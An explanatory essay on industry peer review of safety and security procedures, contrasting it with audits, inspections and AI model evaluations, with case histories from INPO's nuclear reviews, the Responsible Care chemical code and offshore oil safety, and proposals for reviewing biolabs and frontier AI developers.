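# Industry peer review of safety and security procedures in the life sciences and AI

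## What a peer review examines and how it is carried out

In an industry peer review, people who do a certain kind of work in one organisation examine how a comparable organisation does it and report their findings to the host. The reviewers might be biosafety officers from another university or shift managers from another power company. They examine safety and security, especially the host's institutional procedures, including its rules, who may stop a piece of work, who can enter which room or computer system, and what happens after an accident. This practice is different from the refereeing of scientific papers, which is also called peer review. Nuclear operators built the best-known scheme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Some member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and has no mechanism to verify compliance, have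 invited each other to carry out a looser version. The idea is now also relevant to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, though the best-developed proposals there are for review by professional auditors rather than peers.

In *A Peer-Review Mechanism for the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, Revill (2013) uses a definition of peer review from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Under this definition, states systematically examine another state's performance to help it improve its policies, adopt good practice and keep to agreed standards. The definition also fits companies and laboratories reasonably well. Revill adds that such reviews are not inspections or audits. The difference is easy to miss during a visit, because all three involve outsiders asking to see records.

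### How it differs from audits, inspections and tests

These activities differ in who does the reviewing, what criteria the reviewers apply, who sees the result, and what happens after a bad one. The distinctions below are typical, but they are less clear in real schemes.

| | Who reviews | Against what criteria | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The organisation's own staff | Its own rules, or a standard it picks | Management | Whatever management decides |
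| Peer review | People from comparable organisations | Agreed good practice, plus the reviewers' experience | The host, and others if the scheme provides for it | Recommendations, peer pressure, perhaps a return visit |
| Third-party audit | An outside body that is neither a peer nor a competitor | Set criteria | The host's board; outsiders often get a summary | An adverse report that customers, insurers or regulators may act on |
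| Certification | An outside certifier | A published standard | Anyone who asks for the certificate | No certificate, or the loss of one |
| Inspection | An authority that the host must admit | A law, permit or treaty | The authority | Orders, penalties, closure |
| Model evaluation | The developer or outside testers | Test tasks and thresholds for an AI model | The developer; the public sometimes gets a part | Fixes, or a later release |

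Unlike an inspection, a peer review takes place by consent, at the host's invitation. An example of inspection is the World Health Organization's visit every two years to the two laboratories that hold the remaining stocks of smallpox virus, described in King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023). Stiefel, Essix and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, treat consent as the defining difference. They also see a drawback in the BWC's reviews, where the organising states keep control of the objectives, the process and access to the results.

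Auditors differ from peers in background and usually have less freedom in their work. Auditors and certifiers both work through set criteria. *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes voluntary standards, defines certification as attestation by a third party. Peers may also bring a checklist, but they can tell the host that a rule it follows exactly is a bad rule.

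In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out which catastrophic risks it watches for and how it will respond. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether the company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risk. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic had committed to roughly yearly outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could in principle pass such a review every year even if its framework protected nobody.

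Peer review is most often confused with model evaluation, partly because the vocabulary is unsettled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them, "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and "assessment" for both. Most people in the field, however, take "evaluation" to mean a test run on a model. Such a test may show that a model refuses to help with a dangerous experiment, but it cannot show whether an engineer could steal a copy of the model and remove the refusals.

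### From the invitation to the return visit

Peer review has no standard procedure. One of the most detailed is used by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body against money laundering whose members review one another. Revill describes its 2009 rules stage by stage. FATF's members are states, but a review of a company or a laboratory needs nearly all the same stages.

A peer review begins with an agreement on scope and confidentiality. The host and reviewers settle which sites and teams the review will cover, who will read the report, and what the reviewers may copy or take away. Hosts have reason to be careful. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that involved third parties. They list supervised reading rooms, escorts, and logs of every file a reviewer opens as remedies that sensitive industries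 use. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Hosts also have reason to withhold planned release dates from reviewers who work for competitors.

The next step is to pick the reviewers, and it matters a lot who does this. In the FATF, the secretariat and the president choose them, normally one legal expert, two financial experts and one law enforcement expert. They look for neutrality, language skills and experience with the relevant kind of legal system. A laboratory would want a containment engineer, a security specialist and ideally someone who has recently worked at a bench. Under ISO's 2026 guidance, an organisation's interests, as well as a person's, can be a conflict of interest. A reviewer whose employer competes with the host therefore has a possible conflict from the start, which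 is a difficulty for a method that depends on people from the same industry.

The document phase comes next. FATF members return a questionnaire two months before the visit, and the secretariat turns the answers into a draft outline with the open issues marked, so the team arrives with questions instead of collecting brochures. For AI companies, Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four kinds:

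- structural, such as organisation charts and public statements;
- procedural, such as internal reports and system documentation;
- operational, which includes interviews with staff;
- technical, meaning the monitoring systems and the code.

A host can send most of the structural and procedural evidence as documents, but reviewers have to visit the site to examine much of the rest.

The FATF's visit lasts at least seven or eight days, and the team spends most of it talking to people. Assessors normally meet banks and other private bodies with no government official in the room. In a company, it makes sense to take the same precaution and interview employees without managers present. Homewood and colleagues write that employees hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, worry that a confidentiality agreement forbids it, or have pay that may depend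 on the next release. Private interviews help, as does a clear statement from management about what staff may tell the visitors.

Interviews reveal only what people say they do, so reviewers also watch them work. For example, they follow a technician through an airlock to see whether she logs a vial before or after moving it. They ask an on-call engineer to pull up last month's alerts and explain what happened with each one.

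Draft findings go to the host before anyone else. In the FATF, drafts pass back and forth between the assessors, the secretariat and the state on a strict timetable, and a state that misses its deadlines can expect a letter to the relevant minister. A separate group of experts then compares each report with earlier ones for consistency, and the full membership debates it. The African Union's peer review scheme appends the government's response to the report. Brundage and colleagues want a company to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. In practice, this is probably the stage at which a series of reasonable-sounding edits weakens a blunt report.

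The last stages are a corrective plan and a return visit, or at least a progress report. FATF members with minor gaps send an update within two years. Those with serious gaps agree to a list of measures and report back on them, and in the worst cases the FATF can escalate from a letter to a public statement and finally to suspension or expulsion. The risk of losing membership gives members a reason not to ignore or refuse a review. Regulators, insurers and large customers can put similar pressure on a company. Without any such pressure, the reviewed organization can ignore the findings. An AI company could also commit in advance to acting on a review. Homewood and colleagues discuss delaying certain development or deployment steps until the company complies in key areas, or in all of them.

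A FATF evaluation takes six or seven months, which suits a bank regulator and perhaps a high-containment laboratory. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They would reserve deep periodic assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and add extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

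### What the reviewers look at

A peer review of a biological laboratory covers both biosafety, which concerns accidents (a worker's exposure to a pathogen or an unintended release), and biosecurity, which concerns theft, misuse and deliberate release. Reviewers could assess both against ISO 35001, *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019, amended 2024). The standard applies to any organisation that works with, stores, transports or disposes of hazardous biological materials, except laboratories that test food and feedstuffs. Its headings could serve as a reviewer's agenda with little change: maintenance of equipment, physical security, the inventory of biological materials, the reliability of personnel, emergency exercises, transport, incidents and corrective action.

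Reviewers can check something by hand under each heading. For the inventory, a reviewer can pick ten entries and ask to see the vials, which catches losses, then pick ten vials and look for their entries, which catches undeclared stock. For staff access, the reviewer compares the list of badges that open the containment suite with the list of current staff whose training is up to date. Experience helps most with incident reports, because a reviewer who runs similar work elsewhere has a fair idea of how many small spills to expect. A laboratory with no recorded spill in five years may have been very careful, or its staff may have stopped reporting.

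ISO 35001 has limits as a yardstick. It describes a management system, in which an organisation plans its controls, applies them, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. King's College London explains that the standard does not focus on hardware or prescribe specific practices, though it does produce a documentary record that an outside body can audit. The 139-page guidance of 2026 adds no requirements. A laboratory could therefore follow every step and keep good records while misjudging its own risks. King's College London recommends that high-risk laboratories adopt the standard and also take part in peer reviews of counterpart laboratories. Both seem necessary, because the standard sets out what to examine and visiting peers can judge whether the laboratory's answers are good enough.

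The standard has a heading for the control of suppliers but none for customers. This gap hardly matters to a university laboratory, but it is serious for a company that makes synthetic DNA, because the main safeguard there is synthesis screening, which checks what a customer orders and who the customer is. Reviewers of such a company need screening criteria from another source.

In an AI company, the closest equivalent to a laboratory's freezer is the store of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them has the model. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which came out of a dialogue between American, Chinese and other experts, extends the term "biosecurity" in the context of AI to cover the theft of model weights that could materially assist misuse. Reviewers would want to know how many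 people can access the weights and whether anyone would notice a very large file being transferred out of the company.

For release decisions, a reviewer checks who signed off, what evidence they had, and whether the safety team could have said no. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or approve early to meet a launch date. A reviewer who compares successive drafts of a risk assessment with the launch calendar has some chance of detecting this pressure. Brundage and colleagues also insist on examining internal use, since a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. A company may let a new model write code or run experiments on its own systems well before the public hears of it, so the reviewer checks what permissions the model has and who monitors its work. The best way to review incident response is probably to take the last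 real incident and reconstruct who noticed it, how long that took, and whom they told.

Reviewers of AI companies have less developed criteria to work from. They can start with the company's own safety framework, but Homewood and colleagues point out that its commitments are often open to interpretation, and that OpenAI called the risk thresholds in its first framework "speculative". They suggest translating a framework into concrete controls and checking each one, or into processes and rating how mature each is. Both methods require someone to interpret the vague commitments, and if the company does all of the interpreting, the review is much less useful.

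### Why published policies are not enough

A published policy states what a company intends to do, and Brundage and colleagues explain why outsiders can't learn much more from public documents. These documents rarely give the exact conditions of a safety test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some systems run only inside the company or go to a few selected customers. Some secrecy is also legitimate, because a full account of a safeguard helps people who want to break it, just as publishing a laboratory's alarm codes and freezer plans would make it less safe.

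Reviewers have to go inside the organization, and the case for using peers is that they know where to look. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of possible reviewer for an AI company. They rate the big accounting firms high on compliance work and handling sensitive information but low on AI expertise. They rate specialist AI evaluation firms high on AI expertise but low on compliance experience, and suggest pairing the two. They do not include rival AI companies, although a rival's staff have sat in the same kind of release meeting and know which control people switch off when a deadline is close. It is plausible that this familiarity would help them as reviewers, but the argument does not rest on measured results.

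The same familiarity gives peers reasons to be lenient. The host's staff may review them next year, and they may want to work for the host later. They may not recognise a bad habit that is common across the industry, and if they do, a harsh report could prompt a regulator to act against every company. Paid auditors have conflicts of interest too. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients and may sell them other services, and that either can produce an overly favourable finding. Peer reviews can still be frank. Revill quotes a remark that the FATF's reports on its own members would turn most disarmament diplomats' hair white. But the FATF chooses its own assessors, publishes its reports and can expel a member, and few voluntary schemes between companies are likely to start with all of those powers.

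### What a favourable review is worth: an invented example

A false pass is a favourable review of an organisation whose practices are inadequate. The following example uses invented figures to calculate how much damage false passes do.

Suppose that before any review there is a 60% chance that a host's practices are adequate. Reviewers pass 90% of adequate hosts. They also pass 40% of inadequate ones, because the host chooses what they see: the newest laboratory, the best-run shift, the talkative manager. Out of 100 such hosts, 60 are adequate and 54 of those pass. Of the 40 inadequate hosts, 16 pass as well. That makes 70 passes, of which 54 are deserved:

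P(adequate | pass) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.70 ≈ 77%

The review has moved an observer from 60% to 77%, which is something, but nearly one pass in four is false.

Now let the reviewers choose the sample. They name the rooms on the morning of the visit and draw the interviewees from the staff list, and the false pass rate falls from 40% to 10%. The 54 deserved passes stay as they were, and only 4 inadequate hosts get through:

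P(adequate | pass) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 93%

Fairer reviewers would improve the result only slightly if the host still chose the sample. Even if they passed every adequate host instead of nine in ten, the chance that a passing host is adequate would be 60 / 76, or about 79%. If reviewers passed every host, adequate or not, a pass would leave the observer's estimate at the original 60%, regardless of the length of the visit or the report.

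The real numbers are unknown, and practices are seldom simply adequate or inadequate. The starting figure may also differ between groups. If mainly well-run organisations volunteer, it is higher for them, and we learn less from a pass. But the example shows why hosts might resist the better design, in which the reviewers choose the sample. Under that design, 58 hosts in 100 pass instead of 70. The twelve that lose their pass all have inadequate practices, and in a voluntary scheme each can decline to hand over the staff list.

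## Nuclear and chemical companies set the precedents, 1979 to 2026

In March 1979 a stuck valve and a misled control room crew let part of a reactor core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. President Carter appointed a commission to find out why, and it concluded that obeying the regulations had not been enough. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, quotes the commission's advice that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". The electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979.

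INPO describes its own work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of nuclear plants. The chapter is flattering but specific about procedure. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously, and there are now 22 of them. Their chief executives fill most of the board, and their dues, which rise with the number of sites and reactors, pay for most of a budget of about $110 million.

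### Why the utilities agreed to police one another

The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Joseph Rees, who argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the utilities learned from Three Mile Island that the public and politicians would punish all of them for the failure of any one. A well-run company in Illinois could lose its licence to build, or its investors, because of a badly run one in Pennsylvania, so it had a selfish reason to care how the other company trained its operators. Rees called the result "communitarian regulation", in which members of an industry hold one another to shared standards. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO gives much the same reason for its members' support. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) repeats the industry's saying that an accident anywhere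 is an accident everywhere.

Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's insurance, every reactor operator in the country owes a contribution, which can now be more than $150 million per reactor. The utilities also had little to lose by letting other power companies into their plants, because in 1979 most of them were regional monopolies and did not compete with each other for customers.

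A shared danger gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, but it also lets a company spend less on safety at its own plant and rely on the others' good record. The utilities also needed a way to find such a company and make it change.

### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO has about 305 permanent staff and borrows many more people. Utilities lend it engineers and managers for 18 to 24 months, and loaned and liaison employees make up about a third of its technical staff. For 2025 INPO also expected about 650 people from the industry to join its teams for short assignments. A visiting team therefore mixes full-time evaluators, who can compare many plants, with people who will soon return to their own plants. These peers also learn from the visits, and INPO regards bringing new ideas home as part of the purpose.

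In 1991, according to GAO, INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months. It now visits roughly every two years, alternating between full reviews and midpoint reviews. A full review involves 18 to 25 people and also counts as a peer review under the World Association of Nuclear Operators. A midpoint review can be much smaller, with a basic team of four: the INPO employee who follows that plant all year, a specialist in how organisations work, someone to present the results, and one peer from the industry. INPO adds people if the plant's recent record is worse.

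The evaluators compare what they find with written performance objectives, their own experience and the best practice they have seen elsewhere. A full review covers operations, maintenance, engineering, radiological protection, chemistry, training, emergency preparedness, fire protection and industrial safety, as well as matters that run across departments, such as work scheduling and learning from mistakes. The evaluators also put operating crews through simulated emergencies. Some of them come earlier to watch a refuelling outage, which is a harder test than a calm week because the plant is full of contractors and the workload is at its heaviest.

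In 2021, for example, 20 evaluators spent two weeks following jobs in all the work groups at Nine Mile Point in New York State. Bradshaw (2021), who represented workers there for the electricians' union, wrote that the team found five strengths and two areas for improvement. The plant had a grade of 2 and hoped for a 1, the best grade. He gave the scale as 1 to 4, but INPO's chapter gives it as 1 to 5.

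At the end of the visit, INPO presents the grade and the findings to the utility's chief executive in person. The team often adds concerns about attitudes or leadership that it cannot fully document, so that the company can act before any problems affect the plant's performance. INPO also reviews the company's head office every six years, because a plant manager can't fix a maintenance backlog if headquarters won't fund the work.

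According to Claims Journal's August 2010 article *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, chief executives must then attend a meeting about the evaluations, and those with poorly performing plants have to explain to the others what went wrong and how they will fix it. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but knew less about two of its coal units. The prospect of shame in front of his peers seems to have made him pay closer attention to the nuclear units.

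Since 2014, INPO staff have also followed each plant's data between evaluation visits, and members report operating figures monthly. Each INPO monitor follows about six plants and looks for early signs of decline. Plants that fall further short get more visits and help, and the weakest need a recovery plan. INPO also circulates lessons from accidents and near misses. Reports at the two most serious levels contain recommendations that every member must act on, and evaluators check on site whether they have. INPO does this because the operators at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open, did not know that a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977.

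### Who sees the results

INPO doesn't publish its grades or its evaluation reports. Its officials told GAO they expected staff to speak less openly if a newspaper might print their words, and they thought a utility facing public criticism would defend itself and fall back on meeting the legal minimum. INPO also measures plants against excellence, so even a decent plant gets a list of shortcomings that would look alarming out of context. In 1990 a federal court accepted that the NRC could keep INPO's reports on operating events confidential, partly because breaking its promise to INPO would make the NRC less effective.

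As a result, the public is not told about some safety problems. GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC decided not to send plants a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned them privately. One case involved a type of relief valve that had the wrong settings at three plants. The industry knew about it, but nearby residents had no public notice of it. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent.

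Two outside organizations see the reports, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) and the NRC. NEIL is an insurer that the utilities formed to cover damage to their plants and the cost of replacement power. Members instruct INPO to give NEIL their evaluation reports, and INPO says that the results affect members' insurance rates. In 1991 the companies that insured plants against claims from the public did not receive the reports. The NRC has its own inspectors at every plant, and since 1990 its procedures have required them to read each INPO report, compare it with their own findings and make sure that the utility has reported any serious safety issue. The inspectors may not take the report away, copy it or use it as a basis for regulatory action.

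This arrangement lets a utility talk frankly to its peers without giving the regulator a list of violations to pursue. But if INPO discovers that a plant has broken a federal rule, it tells the utility to report the violation and makes sure that the NRC finds out if the utility does not.

In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but the NRC had come close to doing so earlier. In 1981 teams of experienced NRC inspectors carried out 10 special examinations of plant management. The next year the NRC cut these to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations, which the responsible NRC staff considered more comprehensive. A good peer review scheme can thus give a regulator a reason to do less, but doing less is justified only if the scheme maintains its standards afterwards.

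If a member ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive can speak to the member's chief executive and then to the member's board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the membership. Members have reason to respond before then, because the insurer reads the same reports and the NRC can close the plant.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Rees examined the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which involved nearly all of these pressures. The record is unusually full because the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, forwarded to the NRC a twelve-page letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, marked "private and confidential" (Austin 1988). In it, Pate described what INPO had told the company over three years and what the company had done about it.

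In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that performance was declining. According to notes for the chief executive, managers and supervisors showed a "pervasive unwillingness" to confront poor work, and plant managers expected head office to overrule them if they enforced high standards. INPO came back earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. The company's managers were defensive, so Pate wrote to the chief executive again. In June 1986 the NRC issued its own critical assessment, citing sloppy work and complacency. By that autumn INPO had raised the grade to 4.

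On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired in late 1986 to sit with the shifts and make them more professional. The engineers told the company's management first, without result, and then went to the NRC. INPO's teams had described the attitudes that made the sleeping possible, but Pate later wrote that the situation was worse than the company had told INPO. The engineers probably found out what INPO's evaluators missed because a crew can behave well for a two-week visit much more easily than for months in front of people who share every night shift.

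The problems continued even after the shutdown. In its recovery plan, the company blamed the operators. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that head office had not fundamentally changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. A month later the plant was back at grade 5, with many of the same problems INPO had listed in 1984. When another INPO team presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was raising all these problems when he had just reorganised.

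In December the company first refused to let INPO see its internal investigation, then allowed one INPO manager to read the file at headquarters. He found about seven inches of interview notes with no written analysis. Witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and fights with rubber bands and paper balls.

Pate bypassed the company's managers and sent his January 1988 letter to the board. He wrote that the low standards at the plant came from head office, where nobody appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the utilities that owned shares in the plant, and the chairman of the NRC.

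The company's president resigned the next month, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group that follows Pennsylvania's nuclear plants. By September the company had a new chief executive (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988). The NRC had also fined the company, and the fine was the largest civil penalty imposed on a utility licensee up to that time (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1988). With the plant idle, the company was spending an extra $5 million a month on replacement electricity.

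INPO's peer reviewers correctly diagnosed the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but that was not enough to make the company fix it. Most of the pressure to act came later, from the NRC. INPO's dated record then showed that the problem lay with management above the control room, and the board could no longer treat the sleeping operators as an isolated lapse.

Pate also warned about trying to solve such problems by adding more overseers. The recovery plan added quality inspectors, outside experts and review committees on top of the plant's managers. He thought some of them were necessary but the total was excessive, because staff would conclude that senior management did not trust the people it had put in charge. He believed that resentment of the General Electric engineers, who exposed the operators' behaviour, had probably made that behaviour worse.

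### From one country to the world

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, nuclear operators extended the argument about shared fate across borders, and in 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). WANO has four regional centres. INPO runs the one in Atlanta, whose members include all the American utilities and operators in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, China and the United Arab Emirates. WANO's peer reviews work much like INPO's, but many of its members answer to different regulators and legal systems, so WANO can't rely on every plant having a regulator like the NRC.

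The meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 exposed a different weakness. A peer review team that assesses how well people operate a plant may miss flaws in its design. Fukushima Daiichi's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, was a WANO member. Verma and Williams point out that decisions made before construction about the height of the sea wall and the position of the emergency generators contributed to the severity of the accident.

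Later that year, WANO's members agreed to shorten the interval between peer reviews from six years to four and to widen the reviews to cover emergency preparedness, severe accidents, the storage of used fuel and some aspects of design. They also agreed to give more attention to company headquarters and to new reactors before start-up. Japanese operators set up their own national body, the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute. Fukushima also bore out Rees's argument, since Germany went on to close all its reactors, at considerable cost to companies that had done nothing wrong.

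### How much of the improvement belongs to peer review

American reactors have become more reliable. According to Claims Journal, they ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s. INPO puts the median capability factor, the share of its possible output that a plant could deliver, above 93% at the end of 2024. It also reports that workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates are near record lows. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years, and INPO says its plan to halve serious events from their 2021 level is "proving to be challenging".

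INPO's share of this improvement is hard to isolate because every American operator belongs to it, which leaves no group of similar plants outside the scheme for comparison. INPO also does not publish the grades that might show whether a harsh review led to better results. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites work from 1998 in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A model can show that the effect is plausible, but its results depend on what the researchers assume the plants would have done without INPO.

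Other things changed at the same time. The NRC tightened its rules after 1979, and some troubled older plants closed, which raised the industry average. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and almost half of the country's reactors passed to companies that earned money only when the reactors ran. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) linked these changes to a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mostly from fewer and shorter outages. So a good part of the rise in output can be explained without peer review. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a company can keep a reactor running when it ought to stop and look for a leak.

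Reviews of a plant's management can fail to prevent equipment problems, as happened twice at Davis-Besse. In July and August 1984, a team of NRC inspectors examined how managers ran the plant. The following year, a series of equipment faults and operator errors caused its feedwater system to fail. According to GAO, the NRC's inspections had concentrated on management controls and missed the potential for so many failures, and the NRC replaced them with inspections that examined a safety system from its design to its hardware. In 2002, workers at the plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The acid had been leaking for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it. In 2003, INPO began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion. Teams that review institutional procedures therefore need someone who will also inspect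 the physical equipment.

INPO seems to have helped, though the size of its effect is unknown. It identified trouble early at Peach Bottom, it spread lessons that companies had kept to themselves, and knowledgeable outsiders, including regulators, think highly of it.

### Start-ups that have not joined

INPO developed among utilities that owned large reactors of a few similar types. In April 2026 Camacho reported that several new companies were reluctant to take part. Of nine companies in an Energy Department pilot programme for new reactors, only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy did not rule out joining, and the others either did not address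 membership or did not reply.

This reluctance is not yet a refusal. Supplier programmes differ from membership, which brings operators regular evaluations, and many of these companies are years away from selling electricity. INPO said that 11 reactor vendors were in its supplier programme, seven more companies had confidentiality agreements with it, and another five were in early talks. It was also inviting newcomers to join an advisory committee that would help adapt its methods to their designs.

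Their hesitation still shows a weakness in the theory of shared fate. A start-up that may run out of money in two years has less reason to worry about the industry's reputation in twenty. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work for the NRC, told Camacho that newcomers question any cost that does not contribute directly to profit and haven't seen for themselves the gains in reliability that established members attribute to INPO. The established companies have the most to lose, and a newcomer's accident would hurt them at least as much as one of their own, but they cannot make newcomers join.

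Newcomers may also have a fair complaint about being reviewed by established companies. Devanney, who criticises nuclear regulation on his blog, argues that the big utilities control INPO and have little desire for new competitors. He also objects that INPO is a monopoly with too much paperwork, and says that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. Reviewers from a company that runs thousand-megawatt reactors could well demand a large staff and a long rulebook from a company whose reactor would fit on a lorry, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether they were protecting the public or their own market.

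Insurers could lead many new companies to join INPO. Camacho notes that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The regulator, however, may be exerting less pressure than before. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has justified plans to reduce inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026), from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, summarises a February 2026 discussion whose participants thought that recent developments had challenged the NRC's independence. If the NRC inspects less because INPO is thorough, and new companies stay outside INPO, the least experienced operators will get the least scrutiny. Any industry with a steady supply of start-ups,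 as biotechnology and AI have, faces the same problem.

### Responsible Care: a code without visits

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, belonging to the American chemical company Union Carbide, released toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical producers launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept a set of principles and six codes of practice, which covered pollution prevention, process safety, distribution, employees' health, emergency planning and the care of products after sale.

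The American scheme began with almost none of INPO's procedures. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. No outside team checked the reports, and no grades circulated among chief executives.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members behaved better than non-members. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their releases of certain chemicals. For each year from 1987 to 1996, they weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the total with their estimate for a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry. Members started out dirtier than others in their branch and improved more slowly. Pollution fell across the industry in those years, but the code did not seem to be the reason.

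This comparison may be biased because companies choose to join, and those that join may differ in ways that affect their pollution whatever the code does. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias in a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They predicted membership from characteristics that make a firm more likely to join but should not directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes, then used only this predicted part of membership to estimate the effect of joining. They found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was enough to offset between three and four years of the average decline.

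Critics think a safety code can go with more pollution because weak firms join for cover. The association's logo reassures neighbours and legislators, but careful and careless companies use the same one. If nobody checks, every member passes, so a careless company gets a false pass. It gets the benefit without the expense and may even feel less pressure to clean up than before. Careful companies then have less reason to spend money on a reputation they must share.

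The evidence against the code has several possible weaknesses. In the United States the code came with membership of the trade association, which companies joined for many reasons, including lobbying, so a member that polluted heavily had not necessarily joined to hide its record. Large, well-known producers were prominent members, and their plants may be hard to compare with those of smaller firms even after statistical adjustment. Non-members may also have copied practices that members developed, which would make the code look less useful than it was. Even so, these weaknesses do not show that the code reduced pollution.

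The best counterevidence comes from the same two economists. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants per year, or 69%. If both results are right, members became better at preventing explosions and spills while they polluted more than comparable plants. The code seems to have worked only where members already wanted the result. An accident destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so advice on preventing one is worth taking even if nobody checks. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, so members would have had to pay for someone else's benefit.

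In the 2000s the American association responded to the criticism by requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems, at headquarters and at a sample of plants. Canadian verification teams had already combined people with industry experience, public advocates and residents from near the plant, which is closer to peer review. King and Lenox's data stop in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001, before the American requirement took effect, so their results apply to the code when companies assessed themselves. Certification makes it harder for a company to claim a management system it does not have, but a certified system can still set weak pollution targets, so certification did not necessarily lower emissions.

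### Oil companies choose between the two models

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the worst offshore oil spill in American history. President Obama's commission on the spill invited INPO officials to explain their work. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the commission might recommend a similar body for oil companies to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. Morris, the utility chairman, believed such a body would have spread lessons about well pressure long before the accident.

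The commission recommended an industry safety institute in its final report of January 2011. It warned against placing one inside the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, because a body that argues for lighter rules will find it hard to hold its members to stricter ones. INPO does not campaign publicly for nuclear power for a similar reason. The oil companies nevertheless set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute in 2011. It concentrated on sharing data and on audits of companies' safety management systems, which federal rules came to require. The center looks more like the later Responsible Care than like INPO. Oil companies also had less in common than utilities did. They competed for the same leases, guarded their drilling methods and relied on contractors who moved between companies' rigs.

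### What differed between nuclear power and chemicals

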